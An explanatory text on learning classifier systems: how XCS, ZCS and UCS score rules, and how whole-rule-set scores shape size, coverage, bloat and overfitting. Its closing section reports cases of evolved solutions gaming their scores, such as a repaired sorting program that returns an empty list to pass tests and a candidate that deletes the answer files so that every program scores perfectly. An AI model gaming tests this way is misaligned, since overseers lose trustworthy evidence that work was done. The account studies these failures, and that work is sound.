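A strength-based system uses one number to decide both which answer to give and which rules to breed. *Learning classifier systems with memory condition to solve non-Markov problems* (2012) explains that XCS instead uses the prediction *p* to guide the choice of answer and the fitness *F*, which depends on the error *ε*, to determine which rules breed.

The idea had a precedent in GOFER, which Lashon Booker presented in 1982. Its rules kept track of how much their rewards varied, and in a later version, the search made consistent rules more likely to breed when too many of the matching rules were inconsistent. Wilson went further and made accuracy the whole of fitness. After a payoff *R*, XCS updates each rule in the action set in five steps:

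1. Error: *ε* ← *ε* + *β*(|*R* − *p*| − *ε*)
2. Prediction: *p* ← *p* + *β*(*R* − *p*)
3. Accuracy: *κ* = 1 if *ε* is below a tolerance *ε*₀, and otherwise *κ* = *α*(*ε*/*ε*₀)^(−*ν*)
4. Relative accuracy: *κ*′ = *κ* divided by the sum of *κ* over the action set
5. Fitness: *F* ← *F* + *β*(*κ*′ − *F*)

The third step turns the error into a score that falls steeply once the error passes the tolerance. Shoeleh and colleagues give *α* as 0.1, and typical values for the others are 0.2 for *β*, 10 for *ε*₀ (when a right answer pays 1,000) and 5 for *ν*. With these values, accuracy drops from 1 to 0.1 at the tolerance, and each doubling of the error beyond that divides it by 32. For a rule's first few updates, XCS sets the rule's fitness to the plain average of its relative accuracies, to reduce the influence of the starting value.

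With the payoffs of 1,000 and 300, the six rules now look very different:

| Rule | Prediction | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| `A:1` | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| `A:0` | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `B:1` | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `B:0` | 300 | 0 | 1 |
| `#:1` | 500 | 500 | 0.0000000003 |
| `#:0` | 150 | 150 | 0.0000001 |

In situation B, two rules propose answer 1. `B:1` correctly predicts a payoff of 0, and `#:1` predicts 500. `B:1` has almost all the fitness, so the weighted prediction for answer 1 is close to 0. The prediction for answer 0 is 300, so when XCS is not exploring, it gives the right answer in B and earns the full 650 on average.

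XCS needs `B:1` for this, even though that rule is always wrong. Without it, `#:1` would be the only rule proposing 1 in B. Relative accuracy compares a rule only with the others in its action set, so `#:1` would get a relative accuracy of 1 there, and its prediction of 500 would again beat 300. Lanzi pointed out that a rule that is alone in its situation has high fitness even if it is inaccurate, so it may breed and harm performance. In the example, breeding can also repair the damage. If mutation changes the # in a copy of `#:1` to B, it creates `B:1`, and the fitness of `#:1` then collapses. The repair also depends on XCS trying answer 1 in B while it explores.

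### Accurate predictions and right answers

A rule whose answer is always right can still have low accuracy. Suppose answer 1 were right in both situations, but the payoffs were still 1,000 in A and 300 in B. The single rule `#:1` would then solve the whole problem. But its payoff would average 650 with an error of 350, so XCS would give it an accuracy of about 2 in a billion and keep two narrower rules instead. A strength-based system would not penalize `#:1`. Kovacs and colleagues therefore argue that the two approaches need different definitions of "overgeneral". A rule is overgeneral under strength if its answer is sometimes wrong, and under accuracy if its payoff varies too much.

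The tolerance also affects which rules count as accurate. If right answers pay 1,000 and wrong ones nothing, a rule that is wrong once in 200 cases has an error just under the tolerance of 10, so XCS treats it as perfect. A rule that is wrong once in 100 cases has an error of about 20 and an accuracy of only 0.003. A designer who needs fewer mistakes than one in 200 must lower the tolerance, because the fitness function does not distinguish between rules whose errors fall below it.

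A more serious weakness appears when payoffs are noisier in some situations than in others. Kovacs found that this can give an overgeneral rule high fitness in XCS, but that the same design does not work against SB-XCS. Suppose that answer 1 always pays 400 in A, but pays 0 or 600 at random in B, for an average of 300. Answer 0 always pays 325 in B, so it is the better choice there. The narrow rule `B:1` makes the best possible prediction, 300, but the noise gives it an error of 300. The general rule `#:1` predicts 350, which is off by 50 in A and by 300 on average in B, for an overall error of 175.

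The general rule therefore looks more accurate than the narrow one, and the steep formula makes its score about fifteen times as high. Although `#:1` has almost no relative accuracy in A, where the noiseless `A:1` is more accurate, it still gains much more fitness than `B:1`. The weighted prediction for answer 1 in B is about 344, so XCS chooses it over the certain 325. The steady payoffs in A have masked the noise in B, much as the high payoffs in A masked the failures in B when the system bred by strength.

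### Why accurate rules become general

Accuracy alone does not favor a general rule over a narrow one. On the 6-bit multiplexer, `001###:1` matches eight inputs and `0011##:1` matches four of those eight. Both rules are always right, so both have an accuracy of 1. Yet XCS tends to end up with the general rule, and Wilson's *generalization hypothesis* explains why.

The two rules get equal fitness whenever they are in the same action set. But `001###:1` is in twice as many action sets, and XCS breeds from action sets, so the general rule has about twice as many chances to reproduce. Deletion works across the whole population and gives the narrow rule no advantage to offset this, so copies of the general rule tend to replace copies of the narrow one. The even wider rule `0#1###:1` has even more chances to reproduce, but it is wrong on a quarter of its inputs. Its error is 375, so its accuracy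 is about a billionth of that of `001###:1` when the two compete.

In XCS, generality comes from how often each rule can breed, so the fitness formula does not need to reward it. Rewarding generality favoured overgeneral rules when a rule's score was its number of right answers.

Martin Butz and colleagues put numbers on this pressure in 2004. If *s*(P) is the average specificity of a random population and *s*(A) is the average specificity of its action sets, then approximately

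*s*(A) = *s*(P) / (2 − *s*(P))

The formula follows from how matching works. A # always matches, and a fixed symbol (0 or 1) matches a random binary digit half the time. At any position, the chance that a random rule has a fixed symbol and matches is *s*/2, and the chance that it matches at all is 1 − *s*/2. Dividing the first by the second gives the formula. If two-thirds of the symbols in the population are fixed, half of those in an action set are, and if half are fixed in the population, a third are in an action set.

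Since XCS takes parents from action sets, their offspring are on average more general than the population they join. Mutation pulls the other way. If it replaces a symbol with either of the other two at random, it pushes specificity towards two-thirds. Butz and colleagues combined the two effects in one equation:

change in *s*(P) per cycle = 2*f*(*s*(A) + *δ* − *s*(P)) / *N*

Here *N* is the population size, *f* is how often the genetic search runs per cycle, and *δ* is the average change in specificity that mutation makes. The factor of 2 appears because each run adds two offspring. With 400 rules, a specificity of two-thirds, a search on every cycle and no mutation, specificity falls by about 0.0008 per cycle. If mutation changes 4% of the symbols, specificity stops changing at about 0.08, or one fixed symbol in thirteen. Without fitness pressure, the population would therefore drift towards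 rules that match nearly everything.

Bull reports that the equation predicted the specificity well in several simple cases, such as a random Boolean function, where generalising brings no gain in accuracy. In a problem with real patterns, accuracy stops the drift once rules start to make mistakes. Kovacs therefore proposed in 1997 that XCS can reach a complete, accurate description of the problem that is as compact as possible. The pressure can also be harmful, because a rule that is wrong once in 200 cases is within the tolerance and will tend to replace perfect competitors that match fewer inputs.

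### When payoff is good enough

Wilson's results with ZCS were good but not optimal. Bull reports that he and Jacob Hurst showed in 2002 that ZCS could perform optimally on several well-known test problems, although it was particularly sensitive to some of its settings. It could probably perform optimally because it makes rules share their payoffs, which the six-rule example left out.

With one copy each of `A:1`, `B:0` and `#:1`, both `A:1` and `#:1` propose answer 1 in situation A, so each gets 500 of the 1,000. In B, `#:1` still gets nothing when its answer is used. Its average payoff falls to 250, below the 300 of `B:0`. If the population contains three copies of `A:1`, the payoff in A is split four ways, and `#:1` averages only 125. The system also taxes `#:1` whenever the answer used in B is 0. A general rule can therefore be strong only while better rules do not share its payoff.

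Sharing solves the problem only if those better rules are present. Without `A:1`, the general rule keeps the full 1,000 in A, averages 500 again and crowds out `B:0`. If the payoff in B were only 200, one copy of `A:1` would not be enough, but three would. The result depends on how many copies of each rule the search maintains, which may be part of why ZCS is sensitive to its settings. Bull showed in 2005, in a similar system, that breeding only among rules that match the same input, which helps XCS, can also disrupt the sharing.

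Scoring by payoff can also work better when a problem is noisy. Christopher Stone and Bull found in 2005 that ZCS did better than XCS in some classes of noisy problems. Averaging payoff evens out random variation over time, whereas scoring by error penalizes a rule for it. However, *FIT4012 Evolutionary Simulation and Synthesis*, a set of lecture slides from Monash University, lists noisy environments among the things that ZCS handles badly. Both sources may be right about different kinds of noise.

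In the multiplexer, noise can greatly reduce the contrast in accuracy that XCS relies on. If the payoff signal is wrong 20% of the time, a right answer sometimes gets 0 and a wrong one 1,000. The error of `001###:1` then rises from 0 to 320, and that of `0#1###:1` from 375 to 455. The correct rule is now only about six times more accurate, down from hundreds of millions of times. This alone does not make payoff the better score, since the average payoffs of 800 and 650 are also close together. But where the noise is uneven, an overgeneral rule can score higher on accuracy, as it did with the payoffs of 0 or 600, while its average payoff is unaffected.

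Bull and Hurst's study and Stone and Bull's are both evidence that payoff-based fitness can work. Bull worked on both and is also the source for this account of them, so independent replication would make the case stronger. But Kovacs's finding that each system has its own weakness also supports the conclusion that the better score depends on how payoffs and noise vary across the problem.

### UCS: scoring the share of right answers

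When the right answer is available during training, a system does not need to infer it from payoffs. In 1991 Peter Frey and David Slate had trouble balancing the taxes and bids of a strength-based system that learned to recognise letters. They instead gave each rule two scores, one for how often its bids were correct and one for how often it was correct when chosen. They used the first score for bidding and breeding, and the second for deletion. The new system performed about as well as the tuned strength-based one and was easier to tune.

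UCS, which Ester Bernadó-Mansilla and Josep Garrell introduced in 2003, uses the same measure of accuracy in the framework of XCS:

*κ* = right answers / inputs matched, and *F* = *κ*^*ν*

The genetic search runs on the *correct set*, the matching rules that propose the right answer. In the two-situation example, `A:1` and `B:0` score 1, whatever each right answer pays, and `#:1` scores 0.5. Raising the score to the power of 10, a common choice, gives `#:1` a fitness of about 0.001. On the multiplexer, `0#1###:1` has a fitness of about 0.06, against 1 for `001###:1`. A rule that is always right can also cover two situations with different payoffs, which XCS would not allow.

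UCS doesn't need `B:1`, because a rule that is always wrong never enters a correct set. It needs only eight rules for the 6-bit multiplexer, while XCS's complete map has sixteen. *Accuracy-based Learning Classifier Systems*, the paper that introduced UCS, reports that UCS evolves this smaller "best action map" more efficiently. Always-wrong rules can still be useful if the problem changes. If the right answer in some situation switched from 0 to 1, XCS would already have a rule for answer 1 and would only need to update its prediction, while UCS might have to find the rule from scratch. Bull cites work from 1999 in which the complete map gave XCS this kind of advantage over an earlier supervised system, NEWBOOLE.

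The share of right answers also does not reflect how much each answer matters. If the engineer set a larger reward for catching dangerous faults, UCS would not use that information. The original formula also scored each rule without comparing it with the others in its set. Researchers suspected that this was part of the reason XCS did better than UCS on a few real datasets. In 2008 Albert Orriols-Puig and Bernadó-Mansilla added the relative accuracy of XCS to UCS, and UCS's results improved, especially on data where some answers were much rarer than others.

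## How does the score of a whole rule set shape its size, coverage and errors?

In whole-set evolution, the search selects each rule set on a single score, so it favours only the properties the designer builds into it. The simplest score is the share of correct answers, which is misleading when one of the possible answers is rare.

### Rare answers and balanced accuracy

Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 patients have a disease and the rules should flag them. A rule set that flags no one is right on 980 patients and scores 98%. Another rule set flags 15 of the 20 but also flags 40 healthy people. It is right on 15 + 940 = 955 patients and scores 95.5%, so a search that selects rule sets by accuracy will keep the one that flags no one. Each missed patient and each false alarm counts as one error, so a rule raises the score only if more than half of the people it flags are ill.

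*Balanced accuracy* averages the share of right answers among the ill and the share among the healthy. The always-no set gets 0% and 100%, for a score of 50%. The other set gets 75% and about 96%, for a score of about 85.5%, so it now ranks above the always-no set.

Balanced accuracy in effect counts each ill patient 49 times as much as each healthy person, because there are 49 times as many healthy people. This ratio may be unrelated to how much harm each kind of error does. A third rule set that finds all 20 patients but flags 245 healthy people scores 87.5% and beats both of the others, although more than nine in ten of the people it flags are healthy. If every flag leads to a risky biopsy, the designer may not want this set to win. A designer who knows how harmful each error is can build that into the score directly. If the score subtracts 10 points for each missed patient and 1 for each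 false alarm, the three sets lose 200, 90 and 245 points, and the second set wins.

### Inputs that no rule matches

The score also affects how many inputs the rules cover. Ishibuchi and Nojima (2007), in *Analysis of Interpretability-Accuracy Tradeoff of Fuzzy Systems*, evolved sets of fuzzy rules with a score that counts right answers. Wrong answers and inputs that no rule matches both add nothing to the score. A rule that is right only 30% of the time therefore still raises the score if it matches inputs that no other rule does. If the designer would rather pass those inputs to a person, the score must penalize wrong answers more than missing ones.

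Many whole-set systems use a default answer instead. One is GAssist, a descendant of GABIL developed for practical data analysis (Bacardit, 2004, *Pittsburgh Genetic-Based Machine Learning in the Data Mining era*). It checks its rules in order and uses the answer from the first one that matches. A last rule that matches everything acts as the default, which reduces the number of rules needed for the 11-bit multiplexer from 16 to 9.

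The choice of default can change the accuracy and size of the resulting rule set. Bacardit, Goldberg and Butz (2007), in *Improving the Performance of a Pittsburgh Learning Classifier System*, compared always using the most common answer as the default with always using the rarest. The table shows their results on glass-type data and ionosphere radar data, with accuracy measured on held-out cases.

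| Data | Default answer | Accuracy | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | most common | 69.5% | 6.6 |
| Glass | rarest | 66.7% | 7.2 |
| Ionosphere | most common | 90.0% | 5.7 |
| Ionosphere | rarest | 93.0% | 2.6 |

Neither policy is better on both. Letting the search choose is also difficult, because early scores can be misleading. On the ionosphere data, the rule sets with the better default had lower accuracy in the first iterations, and an unrestricted search might have eliminated them. Bacardit and colleagues therefore gave each default its own share of the population. The groups competed only once their best sets reached similar accuracy on the scoring cases.

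### Bloat

If the score ignores size, rule sets tend to grow. *Accuracy, Parsimony, and Generality in Evolutionary Learning Systems via Multiobjective Selection* (Llorà, Goldberg and colleagues, 2003) defines *bloat* as growth in size without any improvement in fitness. A bloated rule set can contain useless rules or rules that are narrower than necessary.

One explanation is that there are many more large solutions than small ones. For the 6-bit multiplexer with a default of 0, only one set of four rules is perfect. But 145 possible rules correctly answer 1 on every input they match. Adding any one of the other 141 to the set gives a perfect set of five, and there are 9,870 ways to add two and get a perfect set of six. Once the search has found a perfect set, the score does not favor four rules over more, so random changes will usually lead to a larger set. A second explanation is that useless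 rules protect the useful ones, since a crossover cut that falls among the useless rules is less likely to break up the useful ones. Llorà and colleagues note that researchers dispute both explanations.

Bloat makes scoring slower and the rule set harder to read. GAssist deletes rules that match none of the scoring cases, although it keeps a few spare ones for protection. Such deletion can't remove a narrow rule that matches one or two cases, so most systems also include size in the score.

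### Size penalties

The simplest way to make the score favor smaller sets is to subtract a fixed penalty for each rule. On the 6-bit multiplexer with a default of 0, the empty set scores 50%, and each of the four correct rules adds 12.5 points. With a penalty of 10 points per rule, the complete set scores 60 and beats the empty set. With a penalty of 15, the complete set scores 40 and the empty set scores best. A two-rule set is never the only winner at any penalty, because if one correct rule adds more points than the penalty removes, all four do.

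In many systems the smallest useful set has one rule that matches everything. Llorà and colleagues report that size penalties often make the whole population collapse to such sets.

A penalty on each rule is most likely to remove rules for rare cases. Suppose four rules each find five of the 20 ill patients, with no false alarms. Each rule adds only half a point of plain accuracy, so a penalty of one point per rule would remove all four. With balanced accuracy, each rule adds 12.5 points, so the same penalty would keep them all.

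*EvoLearner* (2021) shows how such a penalty looks in a working system. It evolves logical descriptions that separate positive from negative examples, using the score

fitness = *x* × accuracy − length

Length is the number of parts in the description, and *x* is a weight that the designer sets. An extra part improves the score only if it raises accuracy by more than 1/*x*. If *x* is 1,000 and there are 200 examples, getting one more example right adds 5 to the score, so adding up to four parts to fit a single odd example still improves the score. EvoLearner also limits the depth of its descriptions, because penalties often work better with such a limit.

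Ishibuchi and Nojima measured how much these weights matter. Their score gives points for each right answer and subtracts points for each rule. On a diabetes dataset with 768 patients, they obtained the following averages over 100 runs:

| Points per right answer | Points lost per rule | Rules | Error on scoring cases | Error on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 33.0 | 17.8% | 25.2% |
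| 1 | 1 | 6.6 | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 10 | 2.1 | 22.1% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 34.9% | 35.0% |

In the last row, the search has collapsed to a single rule. The rarer answer makes up 34.9% of the data, so this rule does no better than giving everyone the more common answer. Ishibuchi and Nojima recommend weights of 10 and 1 as a compromise. However, on all six datasets, the error rates they report for those weights are identical to the ones they report for a different score, which also penalizes conditions. The recommendation may therefore rest on a mix-up.

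The designer must also decide how to measure size. *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* (2025) compared a gradient-trained rule learner with an evolved fuzzy one on 40 datasets. The gradient-trained learner was more accurate. It used more rules, but its classifiers were simpler when both rules and conditions were counted. A penalty on the number of rules alone can favour a few long rules, which may be harder to read than many short ones.

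### Description length

A *minimum description length* score measures both errors and size in bits. The rules serve as a way to compress the answers. The score is the number of bits needed to write down the rules plus the number needed to list the cases they get wrong. The best rule set has the lowest score.

In the example of the 1,000 patients, identifying one case takes about 10 bits. The always-no set has no rules but gets 20 cases wrong, so it needs about 200 bits. If one rule takes 30 bits to write down, it is worth adding when it corrects at least four cases. The four rules that each find five patients take 120 bits and leave no errors, so they score better than the always-no set. The designer does not have to guess a penalty, because the trade-off comes from the number of bits needed to describe the data.

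Description length doesn't solve the problem of rare answers, though. The set that finds 15 patients but raises 40 false alarms gets 45 cases wrong, and those errors take 450 bits to encode before counting any rules. It still scores worse than the always-no set, because every error adds the same number of bits.

*Bloat control and generalization pressure using the minimum description length principle* (Bacardit and Garrell, 2007) proposed a score of this kind for whole-set evolution. GAssist uses it, as does the related system BioHEL, according to *Pittsburgh Learning Classifier Systems for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The designer still has choices to make. GAssist has a setting for the initial weight of the rules' length, and in the experiments on default answers, it began using description length only at iteration 25.

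### Pareto selection

The designer can also keep accuracy and size as separate measures. One rule set *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The sets that no other set dominates form the *Pareto front*. On the 6-bit multiplexer, the best sets with zero to four rules score 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%. None of these five dominates another, so a Pareto search can keep them all, whereas a fixed penalty usually favours only the empty set or the four-rule set. A two-rule set that scores 70% tends to disappear because the two-rule set that scores 75% dominates it.

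Ishibuchi and Nojima used a common method of this kind, NSGA-II. It gives rank 1 to every rule set on the front, removes those, gives rank 2 to the front of the remaining sets, and so on. Sets with better ranks are more likely to breed. Among sets of equal rank, those with fewer close neighbours in accuracy and size are more likely to breed, which keeps the population spread along the front. After breeding, the method pools parents and offspring and keeps the best. Each run evolved a population of 200 rule sets for 5,000 generations, scoring a million sets in total.

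On the diabetes data, one run of the Pareto search produced about ten rule sets of different sizes, so the designer could see what each extra rule gained before choosing one. Getting the same range from a weighted score would take many runs with different weights. But on all six datasets, the search with a weighted score found a set with fewer errors on the scoring cases than any set on the Pareto front. On the sonar data, the average error was 3.6%, against 8.6% for the most accurate set on the front. Ishibuchi and Nojima concluded that the Pareto method needed a stronger search.

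Llorà and colleagues tested two other Pareto systems on the 11-bit multiplexer, where they could work out the ideal front in advance. Both systems came close to it, differing only at the accurate end, where the evolved sets still had more than one rule for answer 1 although the default alone would have been enough. The researchers expected a longer run to remove the extra rules.

### Lexicase selection

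Even when size plays no part, adding up right answers hides which cases a rule set gets right. *Lexicase selection*, which Lee Spector introduced in 2012 and Thomas Helmuth and others developed further, avoids the total. *A Performance Analysis of Lexicase-Based and Traditional Selection Methods in GP* (2024) sets out the procedure for choosing one parent:

1. Start with the whole population as the pool and put the scoring cases in random order.
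2. Take the first case and keep only the candidates in the pool with the lowest error on it.
3. Repeat with the next case until one candidate or no case is left.
4. If several candidates remain, pick one at random.

For the next parent, the procedure starts again with a new random order.

The always-no set and the set that finds 15 patients with 40 false alarms give different answers on 55 cases. Under lexicase selection, the first of these cases to come up decides between them. Each is equally likely to come first, so the set that finds patients wins 15 times out of 55, or about 27% of the time. In a *tournament*, which picks the candidate with the highest total from a small random group, it would never beat the always-no set on plain accuracy. With lexicase selection it can continue to breed, and its offspring may find the same patients with fewer false alarms.

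*A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection* (2017) describes the cases as filters that shrink the pool of candidates. Lexicase selection is closely related to Pareto selection, with each case as a separate objective. If one candidate is at least as good as another on every case and better on one, the weaker candidate can never be chosen, because the stronger one passes every filter the weaker one passes and eliminates it on the case where the stronger one is better.

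When errors are decimal numbers instead of right or wrong, usually only one candidate has the lowest error on the first case, so lexicase selection picks it without using the other cases. Epsilon-lexicase selection instead keeps every candidate whose error on a case is close to the lowest.

Noise can also make plain lexicase selection unreliable. *Lexicase selection in Learning Classifier Systems* compared four methods for choosing parents in UCS, so its candidates were single rules rather than complete sets. On one problem, recognising a digit from seven lights that were each wrong 10% of the time, plain lexicase selection performed worst and choosing parents in proportion to their fitness performed best. Most rules correctly described fewer than five cases, so filtering on a few cases eliminated nearly all the rules, and the choice depended heavily on the order of the cases.

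A variant called batch-lexicase selection filters on groups of 100 cases and keeps the rules that are right on more than 90% of the cases they match. It did reasonably well on the noisy digits and was the method that came close to 100% on the 20-bit multiplexer. On car evaluations, where some answers are much rarer than others, tournaments had slightly higher average accuracy on held-out cases when the system learned from 70% of the data, but batch-lexicase selection did better when it learned from only 40%. Both forms of lexicase selection doubled the training time.

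### Overfitting

Any search that tries many candidates will find some that score well by luck. Suppose the right answers to 50 cases come from coin flips, so there is nothing to learn. A random rule set gets 25 right on average, but the best of 10,000 gets about 38 right, or 76%. On 50 new cases, that best rule set gets only about 25 right. This is *overfitting*, in which a candidate matches chance patterns in the scoring cases that don't recur in other cases.

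More cases reduce the effect. With 500 coin flips, the best of 10,000 scores about 59%, and with 5,000, it scores about 53%. In general, if a search picks the best of *N* candidates on *n* cases, its score on those cases exceeds its true accuracy on average by at most

√(ln *N* / 2*n*)

For an evolutionary search, *N* has to count every rule set the search could have produced, because the scores determine which rule sets it tries next. *N* grows rapidly with the number of rules. A condition over 20 binary inputs can take 3²⁰ forms, or about 3.5 billion. With 2,000 cases, the bound is about 7 percentage points for a single rule and 30 for a set of 16. The actual gap is often much smaller than these worst cases, but they explain why a limit on size can reduce overfitting. Without a limit, a rule set could memorize the coin flips by having a separate rule for each case where the answer is 1.

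The diabetes results in the earlier table follow this pattern. With 33 rules, the error is 7.4 points higher on held-out cases than on scoring cases, and with two rules, it is 3.4 points higher. But the held-out error hardly changes, because the smaller sets overfit less but also capture less of the real pattern. On the glass data, Ishibuchi and Nojima found that going from 28 rules to three increased the held-out error from 37.0% to 42.9%, so a smaller gap is not enough reason to choose the smaller set.

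Llorà and colleagues observed overfitting on a Pareto front. They used 2,000 cases of the noisy digit problem, which needs only ten rules when there is no noise. With this noise, even a perfect learner has an error rate of about 26%, but by chance, 23% was achievable on their sample. Up to ten rules, each extra rule removed a substantial share of the errors. Beyond that, the front turned sharply, and the search added many rules to get only slightly below 26%. They argue that these larger sets had fitted chance patterns in the sample and would be less accurate on a new one.

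Running the search for longer can have a similar effect. Ishibuchi and Nojima extended one diabetes run from 5,000 generations to 20,000 and then 50,000. The error on the scoring cases kept falling, but the held-out error did not always fall with it.

### Held-out cases and their reuse

Held-out cases reveal overfitting, but the search can't use them to find better rules. When data are scarce, designers often use *cross-validation*. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, run the search ten times with a different part held out each time, and average the results on the held-out parts. The average estimates how well the method works, and designers can then run the search once more on all the data to get the final rule set.

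The protection weakens each time a held-out result influences a choice. In the coin-flip example, one candidate checked on 50 held-out cases gets about 25 right. If the designer checks 100 candidates on the same 50 cases and keeps the best, that candidate will get about 34 right, or 68%, although it still predicts no better than chance. The held-out cases have become scoring cases for a second, smaller search. The same thing happens more slowly when a designer looks at the held-out result, adjusts the size penalty and runs the search again.

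Ishibuchi and Nojima's comparison of Pareto selection with weighted scores has this problem. When both searches used accuracy and the number of rules, the average held-out error on the diabetes data was 23.3% for the Pareto search and 25.3% for the weighted score. But the weighted search produced one rule set per run, whereas the Pareto figure comes from the best of about ten sets, chosen by their error on the held-out cases. Each held-out part contained about 77 patients, so the difference is between one and two patients per run. Choosing the best of ten sets this way could easily produce a difference that small, even though sets from the same run make many of the same errors. Ishibuchi and Nojima call the advantage only "potential".

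They also describe a sound way to choose a rule set from a front. The designer splits the available data several times, finds which size of rule set tends to do best on the held-out parts, runs the search again on all the data, and takes a set of about that size. Because this procedure uses the held-out parts to choose the size, an unbiased estimate of the final accuracy requires another group of cases that the designer has never looked at.

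With enough data, overfitting and the reuse of held-out cases matter much less, because luck has less effect on each score. But more data can't correct a score that rewards the wrong thing. With a million patients, of whom 2% are ill, the always-no set still scores 98% on both the scoring cases and the held-out cases, and a search that breeds by plain accuracy will rank it above the set that finds three-quarters of the ill.

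## How do evolved solutions earn a high score and miss its purpose?

The rule set that flags no patient and scores 98% is invented, but people who use evolutionary search have seen many real cases like it. For decades they shared most of these stories only by word of mouth, because a run that exploits a fault in the score seldom answers the question behind the experiment, and papers usually report only the version that finally worked. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected some of the stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and selected 32 accounts of work by more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author, so most of the accounts come from people who ran the experiments. The journal *Artificial Life* published the collection in 2020.

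Many of the experiments date from the 1990s and 2000s, and not all of them went wrong. The collection has four groups: misspecified fitness functions, bugs exposed by the search, valid but unexpected solutions, and parallels with biology. In the first two groups, the fault may be in the measure, the tests, the data or the simulator.

### Falling creatures and false jumps

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures in a simulated world with gravity and friction. Each had a body of connected blocks and a small neural network that drove its joints, and both could evolve. Sims scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but the search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some of them somersaulted to travel further.

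A rough calculation shows why this scored well. If a rigid tower 20 metres tall topples sideways, its centre moves about 10 metres, which averages 1 metre per second over ten seconds without a single step. A mutation that makes the tower taller raises the score a little more, whereas walking requires the body and the network to change together. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before scoring began, which used up the energy stored in its starting position.

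Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, using a different simulator. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some runs produced a tall tower that stood still and scored well because its centre of gravity was high from the start.

Krcah then changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that was closest to the ground at the start. A motionless tower now scored nothing, and some of the new creatures scored almost ten times as high as before. When he watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so the foot swung high into the air and earned a high score without the creature jumping.

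A third definition might use the height of the lowest block at each moment. A standing tower would still score nothing, but a tall creature could score well by lifting its feet faster than its head fell. Each definition fits a good jump, but also fits some other behavior that may be easier to evolve.

Sometimes the measure omits a condition that no expert would think to state. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that met the formal specification and outperformed two earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer's team tried to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, using a standard criterion from geology as the score. The search found layouts that scored very highly, but an expert dismissed them as absurd because they were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks.

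### Tests that an empty list can pass

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. The user writes a set of tests, and the fitness of each modified program is the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a program that sometimes failed to sort a list of numbers. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, and this program passed because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order.

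A test for a sorting program must check that the output is in order and that it contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. If the test checks only the order, a program can pass by returning an empty list. Requiring the output to be as long as the input would rule that out, but a list of zeros would still pass. People who write tests for human programmers can often check only the order, since a programmer repairing a sorting program will not normally return nothing.

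In another repair experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the right answers, stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores although they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran. The scoring code gave full marks when the files were missing, so the other candidates got perfect scores too.

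The deletion gave that candidate no lasting advantage over its rivals, so selection need not have favoured it. The failure required only that one program happened to delete files and that the evaluator had left its own files where programs could delete them. From then on, the scores contained no information about which programs worked.

A third project limited how much processor time a candidate could use, to stop programs from running out of control. GenProg produced programs that slept forever and never reached the limit, because they performed no computation. Lehman and colleagues report that in all three cases the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour.

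### A pattern in the order of the cases

A score can also go wrong when the formula is sound but the scoring cases have a regularity that the designer did not notice. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks to study how a network can learn a new task without forgetting an old one. Each network controlled an agent that met a series of objects, some food and some poison, and received a reward or a punishment when it ate one. The researchers randomly chose which objects were edible in each generation, so evolution could not build the answer into the network and the agent had to learn it during its lifetime.

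Some networks did very well with almost no connections, and they ignored most of the information about the objects. The researchers found that they had always presented food and poison alternately. A network could therefore succeed by reversing its last result, which amounts to two rules:

- IF the last object was food THEN leave the next one.
- IF the last object was poison THEN eat the next one.

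The fix was to randomise the order. If food and poison are equally common, these two rules are then right only half the time.

Unlike overfitting, this problem would not have shown up on held-out cases generated by the same procedure, because food and poison would have alternated there too. The clue was the structure of the networks, which were too simple to have learned what their scores implied.

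### Faults in the simulator

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the system that brings aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the drums' braking pressure. A good solution stops the aircraft quickly without putting too much stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

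He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. Some solutions applied a force too large for the computer to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero. In the same way, a 16-bit counter can hold values up to 65,535, and adding 1 takes it back to 0. The simulator recorded no force and therefore no stress, so a solution that would have been disastrous on a real ship got a perfect score.

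Feldt's measure was reasonable, since engineers want low stress, but the simulator supplied the wrong stress value. He then proposed using evolutionary search to find bugs and clarify requirements, and later researchers counted this among the important early work on search in software engineering.

Evolution can exploit a simulator's deliberate approximations just as it exploits bugs. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells. In one long step, the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out with a strong force, and the robots vibrated across the ground.

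Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and adjusted the calculation of the time step. The approximation may have worked well for most bodies, but a search selects for bodies that score higher because of the approximation's errors.

Fixing one fault that the search has found may leave others. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. Their energy model was well tested, but the search achieved a low energy by placing all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to prevent this. The next results also had low energy but broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

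### Organisms that stopped copying when tested

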